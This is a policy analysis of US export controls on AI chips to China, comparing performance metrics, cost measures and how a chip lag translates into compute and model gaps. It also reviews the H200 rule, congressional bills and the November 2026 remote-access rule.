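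BIS could prevent such jumps by always measuring at 8 bits. The B30A, which the administration refused in November 2025, would then score about 18,000, below the ceiling of 21,000 in the H200 rule that the administration published two months later. Its memory bandwidth is also below the limit, so it would have qualified. But if developers switch to training with 4-bit numbers, an 8-bit measure will not capture the improvement they care about.

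Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar objection to Nvidia's account of its progress. The company advertised a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024 by comparing speed at 16-bit precision with speed at 4-bit precision, and the 4-bit figure also assumed sparsity. They calculate that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they doubt that number formats can keep getting shorter.

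Published figures for the same chip also differ. The B300's TPP is 54,000 based on SemiAnalysis's speed, about 56,000 based on the ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues' paper, and 60,000 based on the speed that Domino Theory reported. Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth of 22,000 gigabytes per second for Rubin in January but now lists 19,200. Estimates of TPP for Huawei's 910C run from about 12,000 to the 12,800 implied by TrendForce (2025). The difference is 7 percent, while Moolenaar's bill would let American chips exceed the Chinese chip by only 10 percent.

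### Training a model and running one

Training speed depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic and, when thousands of chips share the job, on the links between them. Running a model has two stages. First the chip reads the user's prompt, and because it can process many tokens (words or parts of words) at once, arithmetic speed is the limit. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can do so.

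Suppose a user gives a 70-gigabyte model a 10,000-token document and gets a 1,000-token answer. If each parameter takes one byte and needs two operations per token, reading the document takes 1.4 × 10^15 operations, and writing the answer requires moving 70,000 gigabytes of data. The table shows how long each chip would need at its peak speed with a single user. It also includes the Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory.

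| | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4.7 | 17.5 | 22.2 |
| H200 | 0.7 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| B300 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Rubin | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.5 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.4 | 17.5 | 18.9 |

Rubin has 59 times the H20's TPP but finishes this job only six times as fast. Rubin's speed advantage would be larger with many users at once, because arithmetic would matter more.

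Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for generating output and training. It advertised a card built on the 950PR as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). The card's TPP is also 2.87 times the H20's (6,800 versus 2,368). But the card has only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, so it would be much slower than the H20 at generating output.

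A Chinese company could also use the H20 and the 950PR together. With a document ten times as long, an H20 would spend 47 seconds reading and 17.5 seconds writing. If a 950PR did the reading, the H20 would be free for nearly three-quarters of those 64.5 seconds. The company would need software and fast links to pass the work between the chips. Even so, an American chip with a very low TPP could be valuable to a buyer that already has Chinese chips to do the arithmetic.

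When the US government has limited a chip specification, Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that stay under the limit, such as the A800 and the H20. After new restrictions in April 2025, it planned the RTX 6000D with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under a limit of 1,400, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia's new B30A chip*.

The H200 rule limits both TPP and memory bandwidth, which makes it harder to design around. But the Bureau of Industry and Security leaves memory that a chip reaches through its interconnect out of the memory bandwidth count, provided that the exporter counts this traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule doesn't limit. A designer could in principle attach extra memory that way, though the cap on exports at half of American sales makes this less tempting.

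### When 72 chips act as one

According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the links between the 72 chips in a Rubin rack are so fast that the chips behave like a single accelerator. Huawei uses the same approach to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, joins 384 of the older 910C chips across 16 cabinets and does slightly more 16-bit operations per second than a Rubin rack. The planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would link up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips and do about six times as many 4-bit operations per second as a Rubin rack.

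Huawei would be ahead if the distance were measured by the largest linked system. But its SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets, so one Nvidia Rubin rack does about 25 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the SuperPoD does per cabinet. The Institute for Progress considers comparisons between whole systems misleading, because customers can network Nvidia's servers into larger clusters too. It thinks performance per dollar and the number of chips each company can make matter more. That seems right for total computing power, though fast links across hundreds of chips do help with models too large for a few chips.

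A limit on the whole cluster avoids the question of what counts as one chip. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold at 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to about 86 Rubin chips, a little more than one rack. It is also equivalent to about 5,070 H20s, which together have 12 times as much memory bandwidth as the 86 Rubins. A cluster limit written only in TPP is therefore much looser for companies that mainly want to run models.

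### Cost per unit of useful work

A buyer cares most about what it costs to train a model or answer a question. A regulator could define the lag by that cost, for example by requiring that the same work cost a Chinese company at least twice as much on exported chips as on the best American ones. This rule would block exports of a chip like the B30A, which has half the performance at about half the price.

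The gaps look smaller per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 had 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only 5.16 times its TPP per dollar. The B300's advantage over the H200 fell from 3.54 times to 2.57 times. They used the prices of single chips, but customers also pay for the server. The Institute for Progress put the price of an eight-chip server at about $150,000 with H20s and $400,000 to $500,000 with H200s, and also estimated prices for B30A and B300 servers. Dividing each server's price by its speed gives the relative cost of each kind of work, excluding electricity and networking.

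| | H20 | H200 | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 8-bit arithmetic (B300 = 1) | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Cost of memory bandwidth (B300 = 1) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 |

The H20 was expensive for training models but the cheapest of the four chips for writing text to a few users at a time. By that second measure, the US government allowed China to buy a chip that was ahead of Nvidia's best. A cost limit would have to specify the task, and would probably need separate figures for training, reading and writing.

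It would also need reliable prices. Nvidia usually doesn't publish prices for its data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the chips they studied out of their cost analysis because they lacked data. Epoch AI found that Huawei's 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming that a B300 costs $40,000. At the Institute for Progress's price of $53,000, Huawei's chip would provide about a third more bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

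Nvidia can also increase the lag without changing the chip by charging Chinese customers more, or reduce it by offering them a discount. The US government has some influence over the price through its 25 percent charge on the H200. If Nvidia passed all of the charge on, the H200's relative cost of arithmetic would rise from 1.9 to about 2.3. Beijing could offset that increase with a subsidy.

Chipmakers' claims about cost are a poor substitute for data. Nvidia says that a Rubin rack produces text at one-tenth of the cost of an earlier Blackwell rack. That improvement is far larger than the gain in any single specification, such as 4-bit speed (about 3.5 times Blackwell's) or memory bandwidth (2.4 times). Faster links and better software could account for much of the difference, but Nvidia also chose the model, prompt length and required response speed for the comparison, and it says the results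 may change.

### Measured speed on standard tasks

A regulator could instead time chips on a fixed set of jobs. This would account for software and how well the parts of a chip work together, and correct for optimistic specifications like those of Huawei's 910C. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak speeds, but they note that Nvidia bases its peak speeds on a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats.

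Much of what this testing requires already exists. SemiAnalysis runs public tests of how fast chips run models, and the laboratories that check specifications under the H200 rule could run a standard model while they have the chips. BIS would have to choose the test tasks and replace them as models change. If the limit were tied to China's own chips, BIS would also need to obtain Huawei's newest chips and the software that Chinese customers use with them.

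Training performance is harder to test because the results that matter come from thousands of chips working together, which a laboratory with a few samples cannot reproduce. Test results also depend on software. Nvidia could submit a chip with slow software and release faster software after the export. Even without such intent, engineers usually get more performance from a chip as they learn to use it, so a chip that passed in January might fail in December, when the buyer already has it.

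Specifications avoid this because they are properties of the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building compliance checks into AI chips, argues that technical thresholds are always imperfect but workable. As evidence, it says that smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the October 2023 controls. Nvidia's legal sales of the H20 are a large exception.

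It met the export limits because BIS did not limit memory bandwidth, an omission that is easier to fix than the problems with prices or software. The most practical approach is probably to limit TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect together, with a separate 8-bit figure so that a new 4-bit mode does not distort the comparison. Officials could use timed tests and cost estimates to help decide where to set the limits, but not to rule on individual shipments.

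## Whether the lag erodes as older chips accumulate

A lag limits how good each exported chip can be, but buyers keep their old chips when they buy new ones. Critics who say that a lag erodes over time may have any of three things in mind:

- The best chip China can import might get closer to the American frontier.
- China's aggregate compute, which counts its chips and weights each by its performance, might get closer to America's.
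- Chinese developers might build the same models as American ones anyway, only later.

The gap in total compute can shrink even if every exported chip stays the required distance behind the frontier. Chinese models can also trail by only a few months even when Chinese chips trail by years.

### The gap between chips

If chip performance doubles every *d* years, a lag of *L* years leaves the frontier chip faster by a factor of:

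2^(*L* ÷ *d*)

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015. That is a doubling roughly every 1.5 years, close to what Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, so an 18-month lag gives:

2^(1.5 ÷ 1.5) = 2

A buyer can make up for this with twice as many chips. If the older chips cost half as much, the extra networking would raise the cost of a large cluster by about 19 percent, as with a half-speed Blackwell. Slower progress makes the lag easier to offset. An older estimate for 16-bit speed, from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, would put the frontier chip only 1.6 times ahead.

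If the export limit always trails the frontier by 18 months, a frontier chip stays faster than the best exportable chip by the same factor. Under a fixed ceiling, that factor grows. A chip that is 18 months behind today will be four and a half years behind in three years, when the frontier chip will be eight times as fast.

These are averages, but real products improve in jumps. Rubin shipped about two years after the H200, so the formula predicts it would be 2.5 times as fast. But it has 8.8 times the H200's total processing performance (TPP), partly because of 4-bit arithmetic, and four times its memory bandwidth.

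The lag also costs money. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, so the same peak speed costs about 1.8 times as much on chips that are 18 months behind. When Trump approved the H200 in late 2025, a dollar bought 2.33 times as much peak speed on Nvidia's GB300 as on Hopper chips. These figures are based on estimates of ordinary market prices, and Chinese buyers have often paid more.

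### The gap in aggregate compute

Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of computing power and China with 10. American companies add 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Each year Chinese companies buy half as many chips as American ones, all 18 months behind the frontier and therefore half as fast, so China adds a quarter as much computing power as the United States.

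| | US total | China's total | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| After one year | 200 | 35 | 5.7 to 1 |
| After two years | 400 | 85 | 4.7 to 1 |
| After three years | 800 | 185 | 4.3 to 1 |

The lag stays at 18 months throughout, but the American lead falls by more than half. If chip performance doubled only every two years, China would add about 30 percent as much as the United States and finish with 218 units, leaving the American lead at 3.7 to one. A supporter of the sales could point out that the absolute gap has grown from 90 units to 615, but it would also have grown if China had ended with 700 units.

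The starting totals soon stop mattering because the new chips outweigh the old ones. The lead moves towards the ratio of what each country adds:

long-run lead = 2^(*L* ÷ *d*) ÷ *v*

If China buys half as many chips as American companies do, with an 18-month lag, the American lead settles at 4 to 1. To keep the lead at 10 to 1 with the same lag, Washington would have to hold Chinese purchases to 20 percent of American ones. If it allowed 50 percent, the lag would have to be about three and a half years, which is roughly how far Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia.

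Halving the number of chips has the same effect on the long-run lead as doubling the lag from 18 months to three years, but officials have argued far more about the lag than about the number of chips.

The formula leaves out Chinese-made and smuggled chips, which both reduce the lead. But Chinese production is small enough that imports could easily exceed it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

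### Why the actual cap tightens

The H200 rule caps China's purchases at half the number of H200s that American customers have bought. This is much stricter than a cap of half of all the chips they buy, because they move on to better chips. According to Epoch AI, worldwide spending on the H100 and H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At Epoch's price of $26,000 a chip, $0.6 billion buys about 23,000 chips. Even if all of these were H200s and 85 percent went to American customers, the share that CNAS assumed, China's allowance would grow by only about 10,000 chips a quarter.

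China can therefore buy about 850,000 H200s once, and very few after that. If 100 units in the example represent the earlier estimate of the United States' computing power, the equivalent of 26.5 million H100s, the H200 allowance equals about 3 units. Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, adds about 3 more. If China bought its whole allowance and Huawei kept up that output for three years, China would finish with about 23 units and the American lead would be roughly 35 to one.

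The real lead would be smaller, because this estimate leaves out smuggling, rented chips and other Chinese chipmakers. American growth could also slow. But the difference from 4.3 to one is large enough to show that the lead depends heavily on whether officials add newer chips to the list.

If they added Blackwell, the allowance would jump. Epoch AI's sales data imply that Nvidia's Blackwell sales by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 10.6 million H100s. With the same 85 percent share, half of the American total would be:

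10.6 million × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 4.5 million H100s

That is more than five times the H200 allowance, before counting any Blackwells sold in 2026.

Under a standing 18-month lag, every generation would eventually become exportable, and China could in time buy half of whatever the United States had owned 18 months earlier. If American computing power grew 2.5 times a year, the lead over those imports would be about 8 to one:

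2 × 2.5^1.5 ≈ 7.9

If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the lead would be less than 4 to 1. A cap for each product therefore protects a large lead only while the United States is still building quickly.

### How far more chips can replace better ones

Two half-speed chips rarely do quite as much work as one full-speed chip, because they lose time exchanging data. In a Blackwell rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the 71 others but only 100 to chips in other racks, according to Epoch AI. A Hopper server joins eight chips, so a job on H200s has to use the slower network once it needs more than eight. A bigger cluster also has more switches and cables that can fail.

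These losses make catching up more expensive but do not prevent it. If the buyer loses 10 percent of its chips' output, it needs 2.2 older chips to match each new one instead of two. Good software can recover some of the loss, as DeepSeek's did on the H800.

The penalty is probably larger for companies that run AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. The agent figure also reflects memory and the links between chips, which improved greatly in the newest systems. A buyer limited to older chips misses those gains too, so the factor of two understates its disadvantage.

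Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier. At that rate, a buyer 18 months behind needs about 50 percent more power. Huawei's chips need far more. The company's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin needs less than 300 watts for the same computing power, even including the building's other power use.

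China can probably supply the electricity. If servers and cooling double the H200's 700 watts, the full allowance would need:

850,000 × 1,400 watts ≈ 1.2 gigawatts

Over a year that comes to about 10 terawatt-hours. Chinese data centres already used about 140 in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 in the United States, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. The H200s in Hong Kong lack power because of their location. Electricity may be a bigger problem for the United States, whose new chips add nothing to its lead until they have power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees tightening limits there from the grid, permitting rules and political opposition.

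Chips also stay useful long enough for a stockpile to build up. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured the time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, and designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. At the median, a chip that China receives 18 months late would still have about 2.4 years left. For the H200, the median period ends in 2028 if counted from the chip's own first shipments, or about now if counted from those of the H100, which has the same processor.

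Those figures describe developers who could replace their chips with better ones. A Chinese company that can't has a strong reason to keep using the chips it has, as DeepSeek probably did with those it imported before the 2023 controls. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and internet company, claims it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers can train on weaker domestic chips, at a higher cost, when Western ones are hard to get.

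### Where the two countries stand

Recent estimates of the American lead in aggregate compute range from about 7 to one up to 12 to one. AI Frontiers gave the highest figure in April 2026. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the lead at about 9 to one in October, and Dan Wang put it at about 7 to one in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Customs records suggest a similar ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.

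The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch separately estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s was smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Including the median estimate would raise China's share to about 7.5 percent.

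The smuggling estimate could be much too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure includes servers and cooling, it could represent about a million H100s, or about 800,000 B300s with the computing power of 3 million H100s. At the upper end, smuggled chips alone would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire stock. The paper also describes chips in Malaysia that foreign customers rent remotely, which a count by location would not credit to China. The true lead may therefore be below 7 to 1.

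The gap between models is smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Wang puts the current lead at six to nine months. Every frontier model on Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, although RAND predicted in May 2025 that China would probably match American models that year.

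The gap looks even smaller in test scores. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages depend heavily on the test, since two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will look almost equal. The gap may have started to widen again since the summer. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

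### What a chip lag does to a model lag

An 18-month lag in chips does not put models 18 months behind, because training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Only a small part of that growth came from better chips, and developers got the rest by using more chips and training for longer.

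A Chinese developer with as many chips as an American one, each half as fast, has half the computing power. On the recent trend, it could match the American developer's largest training run about five months later.

The fewer chips a country has, the longer its delay. If each country's largest training run is proportional to its aggregate compute, the delay in years is the logarithm of the American lead divided by the logarithm of 5.

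| US lead in aggregate compute | Implied delay in training |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 5 months |
| 4.3 to 1 | 11 months |
| 7 to 1 | 14 to 15 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months |

In the three-year example, the fall in the American lead from 10 to 4.3 would bring Chinese models about six months closer.

The actual delay of about seven months is half of what a 7-to-1 lead in computing power implies, and corresponds to a lead of about 2.6 to 1. This is partly because American companies do not put all their chips into frontier models. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. China could narrow the gap by giving its best developers a larger share of its smaller total.

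Chinese developers also get more from each chip. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts credit efficiency for some of these developers' progress. US federal agencies emphasise distillation, which means training a model on a better model's output, and have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

*“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China could achieve with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling and other routes. It argues that distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to stop. If this is right, Washington could lengthen the model lag without changing any chip limits.

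The lag also depends on money. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A Chinese start-up that cannot afford a large cluster will trail no matter which chips Washington allows it to buy.

The lag between Chinese and American models has many causes besides export controls, so it doesn't directly measure their effect. Distillation could narrow the lag even while the controls were working, and higher spending by American companies could widen it even after Washington relaxed the controls.

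A chip lag may matter more in future. Frontier developers have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. Suppose the largest training runs then grow by a factor of only 2.5 a year, about as fast as the computing power of new chips does now. A developer with half the computing power would be nine months behind instead of five, and one with a tenth would be two and a half years behind.

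### What a delay is worth

Supporters of controls reply that even a short delay is valuable when AI is improving quickly. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag amounts to about 8 points. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would give the government more time to manage the risks of AI and more leverage in international negotiations.

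Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has described two scenarios for 2028. In the one without such a lead, China catches up with the help of American computing power, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. A delay of a year or two would matter a great deal if decisions made in that period were hard to reverse.

A delay only postpones access to a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, is about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The delay was useful only to the extent that companies and governments spent those months fixing the weaknesses that such a model could find. A government that wants a lag to delay dangerous abilities therefore needs a plan for using that time.

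Rapid progress also makes total computing power more important, which weakens the case for relying on the age of the chips. Parrack argues that as AI systems take over more work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, try more experiments at once and put more AI workers into its economy or armed forces. RAND likewise thought that the American advantage in total computing power would still matter if Chinese models caught up.

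The value of a delay therefore supports limiting how many chips China gets more than it supports selling China large numbers of older ones. In the three-year example, the United States could run about ten times as many copies of a given model as China at the start but only about four times as many at the end, even though every chip it sold to China was 18 months behind.

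## Who sets the limit and who enforces it

Any export limit involves three jobs: measuring the frontier or the rival's chips, updating the limit as chips improve, and checking that sales stay within it.

| Policy | Who measured | Who moved the limit | Who checked sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment, around 2000 | Nobody regularly | Licensing officials, case by case | Commerce, which did not check this equipment in China for five years |
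| Supercomputers, 1996–2006 | Commerce, using industry forecasts | The President | Commerce, through notifications and visits |
| H20, 2023–2025 | Nobody | Commerce and the White House | BIS, through licences from April 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | BIS, in one forecast | Nobody, because a schedule ran to 2027 | BIS, which never enforced the rule |
| H200 rule, 2026 | Nobody | BIS, whenever it chooses | Exporters and outside laboratories |
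| Moolenaar's threshold (proposed) | Intelligence agencies, every year | BIS, using their assessment | BIS, through licences |

Governments have neglected measurement most. Officials described the H200 policy as an 18-month lag, but nobody is responsible for measuring the current lag. Where officials did measure, as with supercomputers, they relied on companies that wanted a higher limit.

### How BIS decides

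A 1995 executive order sets out how the government handles an individual licence application. BIS has nine days to send the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, their officials meet with Commerce, and the Commerce official who chairs the meeting decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days.

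The Defense Department can use this process to contest a particular shipment to Alibaba, but not the ceiling of 21,000 TPP, which is part of a regulation. An appeal against an H200 licence would end with the President, who approved the policy.

BIS is small for the work it has to do. Its budget was about $190 million in fiscal year 2025, and the administration asked Congress for about $300 million for 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much every six hours in the quarter to October 2026. In 2023, CNAS found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region at the centre of most later smuggling cases.

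When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its latest rule, a set of controls on remote access to AI chips, in November 2026, it described the rule as “written by and at the direction of” the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The White House may not have trusted BIS to write the rule, or BIS may have wanted to make clear that the rule was not its idea. BIS now has to review applications under a threshold that other officials set.

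The government also skipped the usual consultation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its powers under a 2018 export control law to impose the rule without advance notice. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### Four ways to move a limit

Officials can change a limit quickly if it is left to their discretion. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 in April 2025, and the administration reversed the decision in July. But a company that designs chips years ahead cannot plan around such changes, and a foreign government can bargain over them.

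An automatic formula, like Moolenaar's 10 percent margin over China's best chip, leaves less room for bargaining. It shifts disputes to the inputs, such as which Chinese chip to count and how many chips Huawei makes.

With a scheduled review, companies at least know when the limit might change. BIS went further in the AI Diffusion Rule and published caps three years ahead, but the forecast behind them was out of date within weeks. BIS sensibly declined to set allocations for later years.

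Congress can also keep the decision for itself, or at least require officials to wait before acting. Either approach makes it harder for a president to give up the limit in a negotiation, but also harder to correct a limit set at the wrong level.

The longer a fixed number stands, the further it falls behind. If chip performance doubles every 18 months, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the frontier chip improves by these factors between revisions:

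| Time between revisions | Improvement in the frontier chip |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.6 times |
| 18 months | 2 times |
| 30 months | 3.2 times |

Frequent revisions keep the limit current but give companies more chances to lobby. In the 30 months from July 1999, the export limit for supercomputers rose 27-fold, far faster than chips improved, partly because officials accepted the industry's forecasts.

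### Freezing the limit for 30 months

The SAFE CHIPS Act would have stopped officials from raising the limit at all for 30 months. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in December 2025, days before Trump approved the H200. The bill would write existing limits into law for China and other adversaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*. A data-centre chip would count as advanced if it reached any one of several limits:

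| | Limit | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, at any density | 4,800 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| TPP, if density is at least 1.6 | 2,400 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| TPP, if density is at least 3.2 | 1,600 | Density too low | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,100 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Interconnect (GB/s) | 1,100 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth plus interconnect (GB/s) | 5,000 | 4,900 | 5,700 |

The H20 is under all of the senators' limits, in three cases by less than 3 percent. Those limits match the H20 about as closely as the later H200 rule matches AMD's MI325X.

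Under the SAFE CHIPS Act, Commerce could change the limits after 30 months only with a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, which includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, Treasury. Commerce would also have to notify Congress at least 30 days ahead and assess what the change would do for Chinese AI developers and for military and cyber uses. The 1998 law on supercomputers required similar reports, which turned out to be thin, but under the SAFE CHIPS Act the committee vote would also prevent Commerce from acting alone.

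A freeze gives companies certainty, but that may be of little use to them. Huawei's 950DT already matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its TPP. If Huawei's faster 960DT arrives on schedule, the H20 will have few advantages for Chinese buyers beyond better software. The frozen limit would then work almost like a ban. That may suit senators who want a ban, but it would defeat the aim of keeping Chinese developers on American chips.

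The SAFE CHIPS Act has not become law, and it is not among the three export-control bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill in December 2026.

### A ban with a congressional veto

The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three bills due to be added to the defence bill, is much closer to passing. According to Faisal, it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

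The bill's 18 months is the length of the ban, not the age a chip must reach before export. If the bill became law this month, the ban could end in June 2028, when Blackwell would have been on the market for about three and a half years. Trump said in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, which would be November 2028 at the earliest, so the ban would constrain him mainly if he changed his mind, as he has before.

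The 30-day window could matter more, because it is not obviously tied to one generation of chips. Congress would see individual licences before companies shipped anything, and members could object in public, but stopping a sale would be difficult. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can overrule such a decision only by passing a measure that the President can veto, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has a similar power over large arms sales and has never blocked one this way.

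By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The act has a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but leaders have removed chip provisions before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. Senator Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

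Both bills would fix a limit for a period and leave the next decision to whoever is in office when it ends, so neither would keep China a set distance behind. For companies, what happens if nobody changes the limit may matter more than who can change it. Under the H200 rule, the limit gets stricter every year unless someone changes it. Under Moolenaar's bill, Commerce would have to refuse every licence if no Chinese chip met the test for commercial scale.

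A yearly review with a published reason for each change looks like the best compromise. The old limit would stay in force if officials missed the deadline, so exporters would have a reason to supply evidence and little to gain from delay. Officials would still need their own measurements to avoid relying on Nvidia's.

### Renting what a company may not buy

A limit on chip sales does little if the buyer can rent better chips. A Chinese company that can import only H200s but can rent remote access to a Blackwell cluster in Malaysia is a generation closer to the frontier than the H200 rule implies, because models trained on rented chips are just as good as those trained on purchased ones.

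This was generally legal until November 2026. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Customers could have their headquarters in China, but the owner of the chips and its parent company could not.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, support this arrangement, arguing that renting sends profits to American companies and lets the United States watch what Chinese developers do and cut them off almost instantly. Moolenaar favoured renting for similar reasons, though only for chips below his threshold. The weakness in the argument is that cutting off a developer would stop its next training run and make its finished models harder to serve, but the developer would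 keep the weights of those models.

The new rule requires a licence to export chips, or pass them on abroad, when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

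At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H200s could do about 10^25 operations in a year, a tenth of the number in a large training run. The threshold therefore allows experiments and modest services but not training a frontier model.

The remote-access rule sets a fixed ceiling and does not require the chips to be behind the frontier. A Chinese company can rent up to 85 Rubins without the need for permission, but it cannot buy one Blackwell. Yet American licences reportedly let some Chinese companies buy tens of thousands of H200s each, while a data centre in Singapore needs permission to rent them 800. The H200 rule and the remote-access rule do not seem to be based on the same idea of how far behind China should be.

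Customers might try to stay under the threshold by spreading their work over many small data centres. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together “linked” data centres, which share resources and balance their work over a network. Ten unlinked sites just under the threshold could still supply about 7,600 H200s in total. Without fast links, they would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could run many copies of a trained one.

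Commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see in online shops and on social media, do not count towards the requirement. That exemption is hard to police, since the chips used to recommend videos can also run language models. An operator would have to know what its customers' programs do, not just who the customers are.

The separate licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries is meant to stop chips from moving on to China. American-owned buyers there keep their exemption only if they file monthly reports. The commerce secretary has discretion to add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

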